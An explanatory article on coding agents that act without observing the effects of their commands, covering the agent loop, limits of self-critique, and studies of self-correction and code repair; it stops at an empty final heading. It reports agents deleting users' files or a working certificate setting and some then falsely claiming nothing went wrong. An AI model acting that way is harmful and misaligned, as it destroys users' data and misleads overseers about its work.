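# AI agents that act through code without observing the effects

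## Acting through code without seeing the result

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It can delete a file, change a setting or start a server only when another program runs its text as code. An AI agent is a language model connected to such a program. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal by observing, acting and repeating until it meets a stopping condition, which excludes a bare model that answers once. People use agents to write software, run servers and sort files, often on their own machines and with their own permissions.

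The *effect* of a program or command is what it changes in the world, which can differ from what its text describes. An agent is *consequence-blind* when it acts without information about what its own actions do, so it may never learn of the difference. Checking its code more carefully before acting can help a capable model avoid some mistakes, but there is a simple proof that it cannot prevent others, however capable the model is.

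### How text becomes action

Engineers call the program around the model the *harness*, and the cycle it runs the *agent loop*. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that requests an operation, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop can run for hundreds of calls, and it ends when the model writes a message instead of a tool call, such as a note that it has added the file the user wanted. It can end this way without anyone having checked that the file exists or is any good.

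The most general tool is the shell, a program that reads typed commands and starts other programs. For example, the *shell command* `ls` lists the files in a folder, and `rm notes.txt` deletes a file. A longer command can chain many operations. Agents also write *configuration files*, which other programs read for settings such as which network port a server should use or how many machines a cloud service should rent. A configuration file does nothing until a program loads it, which may be long after the agent has finished.

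A *unit test* is a short program that runs one piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Agents often run unit tests as they work. Researchers who measure agents usually decide whether an agent did the task by running other tests, the *official evaluation*, which the agent does not see while working. A *sandbox* is a restricted environment that limits which files or network addresses a command can reach. It limits the damage but does not prevent it, because an agent can still misuse any file the sandbox leaves accessible, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

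### What comes back

*Execution feedback* is information from running the code, such as test results, error messages or a record of changed files. How much of it reaches the model depends on the harness. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the description of one shell tool. The tool returns the command's printed output and an exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, but it does not track which files the command changed. The description includes advice to run `git status` afterwards, which lists changes within a project. Zhong and colleagues note that Git misses files outside the project and files the user has set it to ignore.

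A command may print very little about what it did. `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so an agent gets an exit code of zero and no output whether it deleted the right folder or the wrong one.

Control engineers call an action *open-loop* if its result has no influence on what the system does next, and *closed-loop* if it has. A toaster on a timer is open-loop and a thermostat is closed-loop. A model that writes a script for someone else to run overnight acts open-loop. The agent loop looks closed, and for many purposes it is, but with `rm` the loop closes around the printed output and stays open around the effect. (In the literature on self-improving AI the phrase has another sense: Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when no human reviews the improvements.)

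Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing the files they had access to. Among the reports that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm in 21%, and made false claims about what had happened in 11%. One agent erased a file and immediately announced that there had been no problems. The sample consists of failures and demonstrated attacks, so the 68% figure cannot be generalised to ordinary sessions, in which most commands presumably work as intended. But once something has gone wrong, one clearly cannot count on the loop to reveal it.

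The term "consequence-blind" has two other uses. Some writers on AI alignment use it for training on data that the model's actions do not affect, such as training a model to predict text that people have already written. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) uses it for models that judge a request by its wording rather than by what would happen if they fulfilled it.

### Two states, one history

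Let h be the agent's history, which consists of whatever instructions, tool outputs and earlier messages of its own are still in the prompt. The history can also include what the model retains from training, since that does not depend on the current state of the user's machine. The agent chooses an action a based on h. Let s be the state of the world, including every file and setting the agent has not looked at. The effect of the action is then f(a, s).

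Suppose that two states, s₁ and s₂, both fit h, and that a does what the user wants in s₁ and destroys the user's work in s₂. Before acting, the model reviews its plan. *Self-critique* is a model's review of its own output using only what it already had, so the review is some function C(h, a). The state s does not appear in it. The critique therefore comes out the same in s₁ as in s₂, and it cannot tell which effect will follow. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, but the random draws do not depend on s either, so any given critique is exactly as likely in one state as in the other. In the notation of probability,

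P(s₂ | h, C(h, a)) = P(s₂ | h).

A longer chain of reasoning changes nothing here, and neither does a panel of copies of the model that all read the same h. *Resampling* means discarding a failed attempt and generating a new one without showing the model the failure. The new attempt can succeed by luck, but it is still based on the same h.

The argument also applies to an *approver*, the person, rule set or separate model that decides whether a proposed command may take effect. If the approver sees the command but has no more information about the machine than the agent does, it can't tell which of the two states the machine is in either.

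Self-critique can establish that h leaves both states open. The agent can then check which state it is in by taking a harmless action whose output differs between s₁ and s₂, ask someone who knows, or look for a different action whose effect is acceptable in both. But the check must be one that distinguishes the two states. Work on formal languages for describing actions has long studied such checks as sensing actions. *Knowledge And The Action Description Language A* gives the example of an agent that looks to see whether a door is open. If the agent is not facing the door, it learns only that it is not facing the door.

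Other kinds of agents face the same problem, and its standard mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent's observations reveal only part of the state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this model to language-model agents, such as web agents that see one browser tab and have to infer the rest of the site from their history. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that even an agent with perfect knowledge of the best policy cannot follow it if it cannot tell which state it is in. A more capable model may rule out more states by using clues in h that a weaker one misses, but once it has used every clue, greater capability cannot narrow down the state any further.

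Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, proves a general version. Two situations are indistinguishable to an agent if its local information is the same in both, and the agent *knows* a fact if the fact holds in every situation it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Moses's theorem is that if a condition is necessary for an action, then knowing that the condition holds is also necessary, provided that the agent's local information determines whether it acts. To prove this, suppose the agent acts without knowing that the condition holds. Then the condition fails in some situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. The agent has the same information there, so it acts there too, which means the condition was not necessary. Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers in credit. When it loses its connection to the bank, it has to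 turn away even a customer with plenty of money, because it cannot distinguish her from a customer with none and would have to pay both.

In the theorem, what an agent knows depends on which situations are possible. If a startup script sets a certain variable on every machine where the agent could be running, the agent knows without looking that the variable is set. The theorem is about rules that allow no exceptions, whereas most people who use coding agents accept some risk. They care about how much worse an agent does when it can't see the effects of its code.

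### An unset variable

Suppose an agent wants to clear out the files left over from an earlier build of a program, and writes

`rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`

In the command `rm -rf $BUILD_DIR/*`, `-rf` makes `rm` delete folders and their contents without asking for confirmation, and the asterisk stands for everything in the folder. Before running the command, the shell replaces the variable `$BUILD_DIR` with its stored value. If that value is the location of the build folder, the command empties the folder as intended. If nobody has set the variable, the shell replaces it with nothing, so the command becomes `rm -rf /*` and starts deleting everything on the machine.

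People have made this mistake too. In January 2015, users of the games platform Steam found nearly the same line in its Linux startup script, with a variable called STEAMROOT. When Steam's data folder was missing, the variable was empty and the script deleted every file the user owned on any connected drive, according to bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug*. PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux* reports that one user lost the backups on his external drive.

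Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.5% chance that the variable is unset, and that the deletion would then destroy 100 hours of work. Acting without checking loses an average of half an hour of work (0.005 × 100 hours), while printing the variable's value first takes perhaps a minute. With the same potential loss, the check is worth making whenever the chance of an unset variable is above 1 in 6,000. Yet an agent that never checks avoids the loss 199 times out of 200, and each time it looks slightly faster than an agent that checks.

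Rereading the command can show the agent that it doesn't know whether the variable is set, but it can't show whether it is. The agent can then print the value or ask the user, who may not know either. It can also write the command so that it is safe in both cases. ShellCheck is a program that scans shell scripts for mistakes without running them, and its rule *SC2115* recommends `"${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*`, which makes the command fail if the variable is empty or unset. ShellCheck also illustrates the formal argument. It reads only the script's text, so it gives the same warning whether or not the variable is set, but the warning is still useful.

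A deletion command with the `:?` guard is safe if its variable holds the right folder or is empty, but not if it holds the wrong folder. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. According to a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, reproduced in Willison (2026), this usually happened when the model tried to point HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. The model then deleted the real folder by mistake. The guard would have allowed the deletion because HOME was not empty. Printing the value just before deleting would probably have exposed the error.

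Checking the result afterwards is too late if the action has an *irreversible effect*, one that nobody can undo once they have observed it. Such effects are common among reported failures. Of the cases in Zhong and colleagues' collection where the outcome was clear, 40% involved data that the user could not fully recover. Leaked passwords and keys are worse in this respect, because restoring a backup does not undo a leak.

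### Errors that rereading can reach

An *error of inference* is a mistake that the agent could have avoided by deriving the right answer from h alone. An *error of missing information* is a mistake made when h did not contain enough information to determine the right answer. Self-critique can in principle correct only errors of inference.

Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` but deleted the user's home directory, because the shell reads an unescaped tilde as an abbreviation for that directory. This was an error of inference, since the model could see both the file name and the command, and any introduction to the shell covers the rule about tildes. The unset BUILD_DIR is an error of missing information, unless something earlier in the session had revealed the variable's value. The HOME deletions could be either. If the model redefined the variable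 and deleted the folder in a single command, the command's text determined the result. If it used two commands, the result depended on whether the harness preserves variables between commands, and the model may have had no way to know whether it did.

Information can also go missing during a session. Bolin explains that when a conversation grows too long for the model's prompt, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. If the shorter list omits a fact, the agent no longer has it, even though it once read it. Gaps in the model's training have the same result. If a new version of a tool changes the meaning of an option and the model has never encountered the change, self-critique cannot supply that fact, even if a public manual documents it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that feedback from inside the model cannot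 identify what knowledge is missing.

*Intrinsic self-correction* means revising an answer after self-critique alone, with no information from a tool, test, human or other model. In practice, a model can fail at it even when h contains everything it needs. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested tended to miss errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) draws a distinction that may help explain this. Information about a model's errors can be present in its internal states, and even influence which answers it keeps, without being available when the model assesses whether an answer is justified. Chen and colleagues report that unaided self-correction keeps some value for explicit, checkable constraints, as opposed to open-ended reasoning, so a model seems more likely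 to catch an error such as a missing backslash before a tilde.

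## Models reviewing their own answers with no outside information

A school arithmetic problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a wrong answer is a reasoning error that a model could in principle fix by rereading. In 2023 several research groups reported that models became more accurate when they answered a question, criticised their answer and answered again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated some of these experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found that the gains depended on information the model would not normally have.

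### Who decides when to stop

The procedure used three prompts: the question, an instruction to review the answer and find problems with it, and the question again with the model's criticism in its context. The model could go through this review twice. In the earlier studies, a program compared each answer with the correct one and ended the process as soon as they matched.

With that program in place, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues then removed the program and let the model decide whether to keep its answer. After two rounds, GPT-3.5 scored 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K and from 82.0% to 80.0% on CommonSenseQA.

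The stopping rule can raise accuracy substantially without any self-criticism. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If a program crossed out each wrong answer and picked randomly from the remaining options, two rounds would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

Without the stopping rule, GPT-3.5 changed right maths answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The request to find problems may have contributed. In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man spends $75 on yogurt, but its review reported a mistake. More neutral requests lowered accuracy less. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its GSM8K score fell by half a percentage point after one round, which is one question in their sample of 200. The experiments are therefore better evidence that review failed to help the stronger models than that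 it reliably harmed them.

Huang and colleagues traced other reported gains to unfair comparisons. In one task from the paper that introduced Self-Refine, a popular method of repeated self-criticism, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. Only the feedback prompt clearly said that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt and 75.1% after revision. They also tested a debate among three copies of a model, which used nine responses and scored 83.0% on GSM8K. Taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

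### When a second look pays

Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, r the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. The wrong answers make up a share 1 − p of the total, so revision gains (1 − p)r and loses pb:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pb.

If a model is right 90% of the time, and its review corrects a fraction r of its wrong answers but makes a fraction b of its right answers wrong, its accuracy changes by 0.1r − 0.9b. The review therefore helps only if r is greater than 9b. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 start out right and 100 wrong. If the review makes 5% of the right answers wrong, it has to correct 45 of the 100 wrong ones just to keep accuracy the same. If it makes more than one in nine of the right answers wrong, accuracy falls even if it corrects every mistake.

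Equivalently, revision helps when the model's initial accuracy p is below the break-even value r/(r + b), and harms when it is above. If r and b stayed the same from round to round, repeated revision would move accuracy towards this value. In practice, r and b vary with the model, the task and the wording of the prompt, so they have to be measured for each combination.

The stopping program in the 2023 experiments prevents the model from revising right answers, so b is zero. The change in accuracy is then (1 − p)r, which cannot be negative, and even random guessing produces a gain.

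Retrying can bring little gain even when it can't turn right answers into wrong ones. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) had small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters retry only the questions they had got wrong. Before retrying, each model saw the correct answer and wrote itself a hint, which a filter rejected if it gave the answer away. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points. Many hints were too general or contained logical errors, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains.

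### Answers that are easy to check

Newer models have done better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Large, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model on six benchmarks, with no outside feedback on whether their answers were right. The Pro model was Gemini 3 Pro for some benchmarks and 2.5 Pro for the rest, because Google withdrew 3 Pro during the study. On logical satisfiability problems and three word games, one prompt asked for an answer and a second asked the model to check and revise it. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of reasoning tasks, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the model also wrote a separate critique before revising.

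Stav and colleagues scored BBEH's multiple-choice and open-ended questions separately, which gave 35 combinations of model and task. Revision raised the score in 31 of them, and the increase was statistically significant in 19.

The largest gains came on satisfiability (SAT) problems. A SAT problem gives a list of clauses, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₅ is true", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the list. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 75.64% of 234 problems at first and 93.59% after revision. It corrected 42 of its 57 wrong answers and didn't change any right answers to wrong ones.

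Stav and colleagues report fixed and broken answers as shares of all questions. Dividing by the number of initially wrong and initially right answers gives r and b for Haiku:

| Task | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed (r) | Right answers broken (b) | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.64% | 74% | 0% | 93.59% |
| BBEH, open-ended | 28.75% | 14% | 24% | 31.92% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.00% | 20% | 38% | 34.50% |
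| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.00% | 12% | 77% | 13.50% |

When Haiku reviewed its answers to the multiple-choice BBEH questions, it changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Its initial accuracy was 35%, slightly above the level of about 34% at which these changes would have balanced out.

The last row shows that a rise in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model can recognise its mistakes. Haiku changed 17 of its 22 right answers on Humanity's Last Exam to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because it started with 178 wrong answers and corrected more than 17 of them. If its second answers had been unrelated to its first, they would have been right equally often whether the first answer was right or wrong. They were right 23% of the time when the first answer was right and 12% of the time when it was wrong, so the review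 carried some information about which answers to keep, but not much.

Stav and colleagues tested whether models gain more from revision when answers are easier to check. They had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate how easy it is to verify answers in each of BBEH's 23 sub-tasks. The rank correlation between this rating and the average gain in accuracy was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on sorting words and fell by 4.3 points on recommending films, where there is little to check an answer against. However, the relationship is loose. The biggest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic puzzles rated harder than average to verify, and the correlation for individual models ranged from 0.13 to 0.68. A rating of how much reasoning a task requires also predicted the gains, with a correlation of 0.54.

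A checkable answer plausibly helps on both counts. A failed clause shows the model what to change, which raises r, and finding that every clause holds gives it a reason to leave the answer alone, which lowers b. But part of the SAT gain may come from the prompts, because only the revision prompt told the model to go through the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues confirmed that this prompt added no facts or constraints about the problem, but putting the same checking instructions in the first prompt might have captured some of the gain. They also did not make the comparison Huang and colleagues had recommended, between revision and several fresh attempts using the same amount of computation.

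They did not test code. A program is harder to check by reading than a SAT solution, because the reader has to work out what it does on inputs that nobody has listed.

### Better critiques and trained ones

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared several methods of self-correction and concluded that they bring significant gains, particularly on hard problems. Averaged over their models, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 75.12% to 81.77% on a set of competition maths problems and from 18.56% to 40.69% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes specific questions to check its answer, raised the share of correct programs on the Python benchmark HumanEval from 72.71% to 76.96%. But RCI, the source of Huang and colleagues' maths prompts, lowered that share from 72.71% to 67.46%.

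The GPQA result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the starting score of 18.56% is below the 25% or so expected from guessing among the usual four options. This suggests that the first prompt or the scoring was holding the models back, and revision may have corrected that rather than mistakes in the science. The samples were also small, at about 100 questions per dataset. The maths and code results do not have the problem of a below-chance starting score, and they are reasonable evidence that some forms of self-critique helped the models of that time.

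The form of the critique can matter more than the choice of model. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Its score fell from 38.78% to 25.51% with Self-Refine, but rose to 87.76% with their own method, in which the model writes out the task's variables and constraints and then solves it again. The improvement is large enough to suggest that the model was solving the problem afresh with better instructions rather than finding its error. Huang and colleagues' remedy would be to put those instructions in the first prompt and then measure how much revision still improves the answer.

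In the same experiment, revision sometimes failed even where answers were easy to check. A solution to the Game of 24 takes seconds to verify, yet Self-Refine lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 84.69% to 52.04%. Some of these drops may be artefacts. A checklist-based method lowered o3-mini's score from 86.73% to zero, which looks more like a formatting failure than bad judgement.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Along the way, they often test a step, reject it and try another. This is also self-correction without outside information. Counting it makes the case for intrinsic self-correction much stronger, because reasoning models do far better on hard problems than models that answer at once. These earlier checks also help explain why a further review adds so little. The starting accuracy is higher, and the remaining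 errors are ones the model's own checks have already missed.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly review their own answers on a benchmark they built, RefineBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 1.8%, and DeepSeek-R1 got 0.1% worse. When the models were given targeted feedback on what to fix, the stronger ones reached nearly perfect answers within five turns. These stronger models therefore struggle mainly with finding their errors, and can usually repair them once someone points them out.

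Developers can also train a model to find its own errors. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SCoRe, a method in which a model attempts each problem twice and both attempts are scored against the known solution. Reinforcement learning then gives an extra reward when the second attempt improves on the first. *ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to criticise and correct a program in its own reasoning, so that it does not rely on test results when someone uses it. Such training can raise r and lower b, but only for errors of inference.

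### Reviewing code without running it

The best result for self-review of code comes from *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang and Zhang, 2026). Xiang and Zhang gave 116 recent programming problems of medium or high difficulty to two coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. One agent wrote a draft, and then either the same agent or the other one reviewed it without being able to run any tests. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, the share of correct programs rose from 71.6% to 84.5%. The problem statement determines what a correct program must do, so most mistakes are reasoning errors, and GPT-5.5 could evidently find many of its own.

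| Writer of the draft | Draft | After review by GPT-5.5 | After review by Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

Each reviewer brought both sets of drafts to nearly the same pass rate, about 83–85% for GPT-5.5 and 90–91% for Opus. This would be expected if each reviewer had its own break-even accuracy and largely reworked whatever it received. GPT-5.5's review raised the pass rate of its own drafts but lowered that of Opus's. Opus's review of its own drafts used extra computation without changing the pass rate. The choice of reviewer therefore depends on how good the drafts already are.

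Other experiments on code had worse results. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) covers seven models and three Python benchmarks. One round of Self-Refine, with no execution feedback, lowered correctness in 16 of the 21 combinations, by up to 8.07 percentage points, and raised it in four. The models often broke more programs than they repaired. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* also found Self-Refine unreliable for making programs correct, although it works for style, such as readability.

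*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, reports that in the original test of Self-Refine on readability, GPT-4 judged whether variables had suitable names, but nobody checked whether the rewritten programs still worked. The review also describes an experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised ten secure C and Java programs to improve them. After five rounds, the number of critical security vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. The experiment covered only ten programs and one model, but the result is a warning against open-ended requests for improvement, which give the model no stopping point.

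Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied models that repeatedly fix bugs without feedback. The models consistently reported bugs in programs that had none, and broke correct programs at a higher rate than they fixed buggy ones. In the notation above, b was greater than r, which puts the break-even accuracy below 50%, so this process would make most usable software worse. The models often ended up adding and removing the same changes indefinitely. Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a direction in the models' internal activity that controls how readily they edit. They suggest that it represents "buggy code" and can become active when the code is fine.

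The apparent damage depends on which programs count as correct. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an earlier study by Jin and Chen, having six recent models review short Python and Java programs. The code released with the earlier study defined tests for one of its benchmarks but never ran them. Farrag ran those tests and stricter ones, and still found real defects in 79 programs that had passed, so some of the apparent false alarms were justified.

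After Farrag corrected for this, the reviewers wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain the fault and propose a fix. Of the fixes they proposed for correct programs, 28.9% broke the program or failed to run, but the sample was so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. Farrag also cites Kim's 2026 study, *Understanding Regression in Code Self-Refinement*, as evidence that models refining their own code without running it can introduce failures into programs that already passed their tests.

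Farrag's figures allow a rough estimate of the break-even accuracy for a team that applied every proposed fix. The reviewers supplied fixes that passed the tests for about 92% of the buggy programs (r ≈ 0.92). The reviewers would break about 0.059 × 0.289, or 1.7%, of the correct ones. The break-even accuracy is then about 98%, far better than Wang-Lin and colleagues' result would suggest. One likely reason is that Farrag's prompt let the reviewer accept a program and change nothing.

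But these reviewers were looking for planted bugs in short functions they had not written. A model reviewing its own code has to find bugs it missed while writing, and most models in *Self-Correction Bench* tended to miss their own errors. The correlation is therefore probably lower than 0.92 for self-review.

### When someone says the work is wrong

An agent may also revise correct work because someone has told it that the work is faulty. This is not intrinsic self-correction, because the message comes from outside, but the message may not identify any actual fault. Asking an agent to find the problems with an answer already suggests that there are some, and complaining about the answer suggests it more strongly.

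Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in six domains for *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In each task, the agent starts with work that passes every check. It has either inherited the work with supporting records or just built and verified it. It is then told that the work caused a failure. The claim is always false, but the evidence against it is somewhere the agent can't look, such as a partner company's system, so the agent can't settle the matter by rereading its work or running a local test. Mao and colleagues say the agent should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

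In one task, an infrastructure manager reports a website's security certificate setting as the cause of a mismatch. The project's history includes the ticket approving the setting. There is no replacement certificate, so removing the setting would cut off secure access. Three models kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to verify it. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted it, and the site lost its secure connections.

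Mao and colleagues measured damage by replaying a fixed set of later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the site, and counting the failures. They ran 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.06%. Agents were especially likely to accept the accusation when it appeared in the project's standing documents, where it looked like background information about the job.

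Agents were not more confident in work they had just tested. When they had built and verified the work in the same session, they were 7 percentage points less likely to resist the accusation by citing evidence than when they had inherited it with records, although the average damage was about a point lower.

People who run agents can reduce the damage without improving the model's judgement. With GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, a standing instruction to demand new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut the share of damaging runs from 41.89% to 13.15%. Mao and colleagues also changed the harness to block destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time, which brought the share to 11.91%. When the block applied only after the recent conversation showed signs of a false confession or ignored evidence, the share was 10.82%.

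These measures lower b, but the benchmark cannot show how they affect r because none of its accusations is true. An agent that refused every request to change finished work would get a perfect score. In ordinary use, some complaints are right but the agent is equally unable to see the evidence for them, so requiring evidence in the workspace will also delay some necessary repairs. The delay is usually worth it when the alternative is deleting something that cannot be restored, and harder to justify when the change is easy to reverse.

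## Repairing a failed program: test results against a fresh attempt

A failed test shows what a program did, which a model can only try to infer by rereading its code. Coding agents usually show the model its program and the failure, then ask for a correction. The alternative is resampling, or asking the original question again. In experiments that allow both methods the same number of attempts, resampling has often done as well or better, especially with small models.

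### The repair loop

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) described an early version of the repair loop, called Self-Debugging, in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*. The model writes a program and the harness runs it on unit tests. If a test fails, the model receives a message with the result. In some versions it also explains its code line by line. It then writes a new version, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass or the model reaches ten rounds. Most successful repairs took three rounds or fewer.

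One benchmark was MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. The model could see one test, and the other two stayed hidden for the final scoring. GPT-4 solved 72.8% of the problems at first and 80.6% after repairs guided by test results. When it had to judge its programs without running them, it reached 76.4% at best. The difference was larger in translating programs from C++ to Python, where GPT-4 rose from 77.3% to 90.4% with test results and its own explanations, but only to 78.4% without running anything.

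Some of this gain did not depend on the details of the test results. In the simplest condition, the model was told only that its program was wrong, although the tests still determined which programs it had to redo. This raised GPT-4's score on MBPP to 78.8%, a gain of 6.0 points, compared with 7.8 points with full test results. For translation, the simplest condition accounted for only 3.6 of the 13.1 points gained with full results, so the details mattered much more there.

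### Counting the extra attempts

A repair loop gives the model several chances at each problem, and several chances help even if the model learns nothing between them. If a model solves a certain problem in a fraction q of its attempts, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability q = 20%, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 67%. A loop with one draft and four repairs that solves the problem 60% of the time triples the success rate of a single attempt but does worse than five independent attempts.

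Comparing a repair loop with a single attempt cannot show that the feedback helped. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025), for example, GPT-4o's share of correct and secure programs rose from 55.9% to 84.3% when a coding agent could retry after failed tests, but some of that rise would presumably have happened if the agent had retried without feedback.

Resampling also uses the tests. The harness runs them to decide when to stop and which program to keep, but the model never sees the results. Comparing repair with resampling at an equal budget therefore measures how much it helps to show the model a failure, beyond the benefit of detecting it.

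Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repair with fresh attempts using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared the success of n drafts and m repairs of each draft with that of n + nm fresh programs from the same model. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of interview and competition problems, GPT-4 did better with many drafts and few repairs. Ten drafts with one repair each succeeded 1.05 times as often as 20 fresh programs, while two drafts with ten repairs each succeeded 0.97 times as often as 22 fresh ones. Their explanation is that a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right, which is easier to repair.

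With the best split of the budget, repair improved GPT-4's results by 8% over resampling. GPT-3.5 gained little on APPS as a whole but up to 34% on the competition problems, where its success rate was low to begin with.

Diagnosis seems to be the weak point. A test message gives an input and a wrong output, or an error, but the model still has to work out the cause. Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 people to explain the faults in 40 failed programs written by GPT-4. When GPT-4 used their explanations, 52.6% of its repairs passed, compared with 33.3% when it used its own. Of the 80 explanations examined from each source, 32 of GPT-4's were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the people's. On competition problems, even the human explanations led to a correct repair only 14.7% of the time.

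### Taking the failure message apart

A failure message usually combines the old program, the test results and an instruction to try again. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) tested these parts separately on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using short Python problems from two benchmarks.

To study cases where ordinary sampling had already failed, İşcan selected 290 model-problem pairs in which none of the model's eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests. The model then made four new attempts under each of five conditions. A pair counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the visible tests and a further set of tests that appeared in no prompt.

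The "executed facts" in the experiment were the inputs and outputs of up to six tests that the model's best program so far had failed. The placebo replaced them with the same number of generic bullet points about programming requirements.

| What the model saw besides the problem | Pairs solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| Failing program and executed facts | 26 |
| Executed facts only | 15 |
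| Failing program and placebo | 11 |
| Failing program only | 8 |

Resampling solved 25 pairs that the models did not solve when shown only the failing program, and missed 7 that they did, a net gain of 18. Adding the executed facts to the failing program also brought a net gain of 18. The facts beat the placebo by 15, so the extra text alone does not explain the improvement. The test results helped, but overall they only made up for what the models lost by seeing their failed code.

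A later run kept the instruction to write a corrected, different solution but left out the failed program. It solved 23 pairs, close to the 26 for plain resampling. This suggests that the harm came from including the program rather than from telling the model that it had failed. But the program also made the prompt almost three times as long, and İşcan could not separate the effect of its content from the effect of the added length.

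The best two conditions tied at 26 solved pairs each, but only 6 of those pairs were the same. This may not mean that repair and resampling suit different problems, because with success rates of 9%, two runs of the same condition might also have little overlap.

A second sample, of 60 pairs, gave weaker support. Resampling and the program with executed facts each led the failing program by only 1. The comparison between executed facts and the placebo went the other way, with the placebo ahead by 2. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, but it doesn't support the claim that the content of the facts matters.

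İşcan also looked at near misses, where the best earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests and editing should therefore help most. On the 109 such pairs in the main sample, the program with executed facts beat resampling by 10. In a new run on 69 near misses, its lead over resampling was 6, which could be chance, and its lead over the placebo was 1. The evidence that small models do worse when they see their failed code is therefore stronger than the evidence that accurate test results correct the problem.

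### Anchoring

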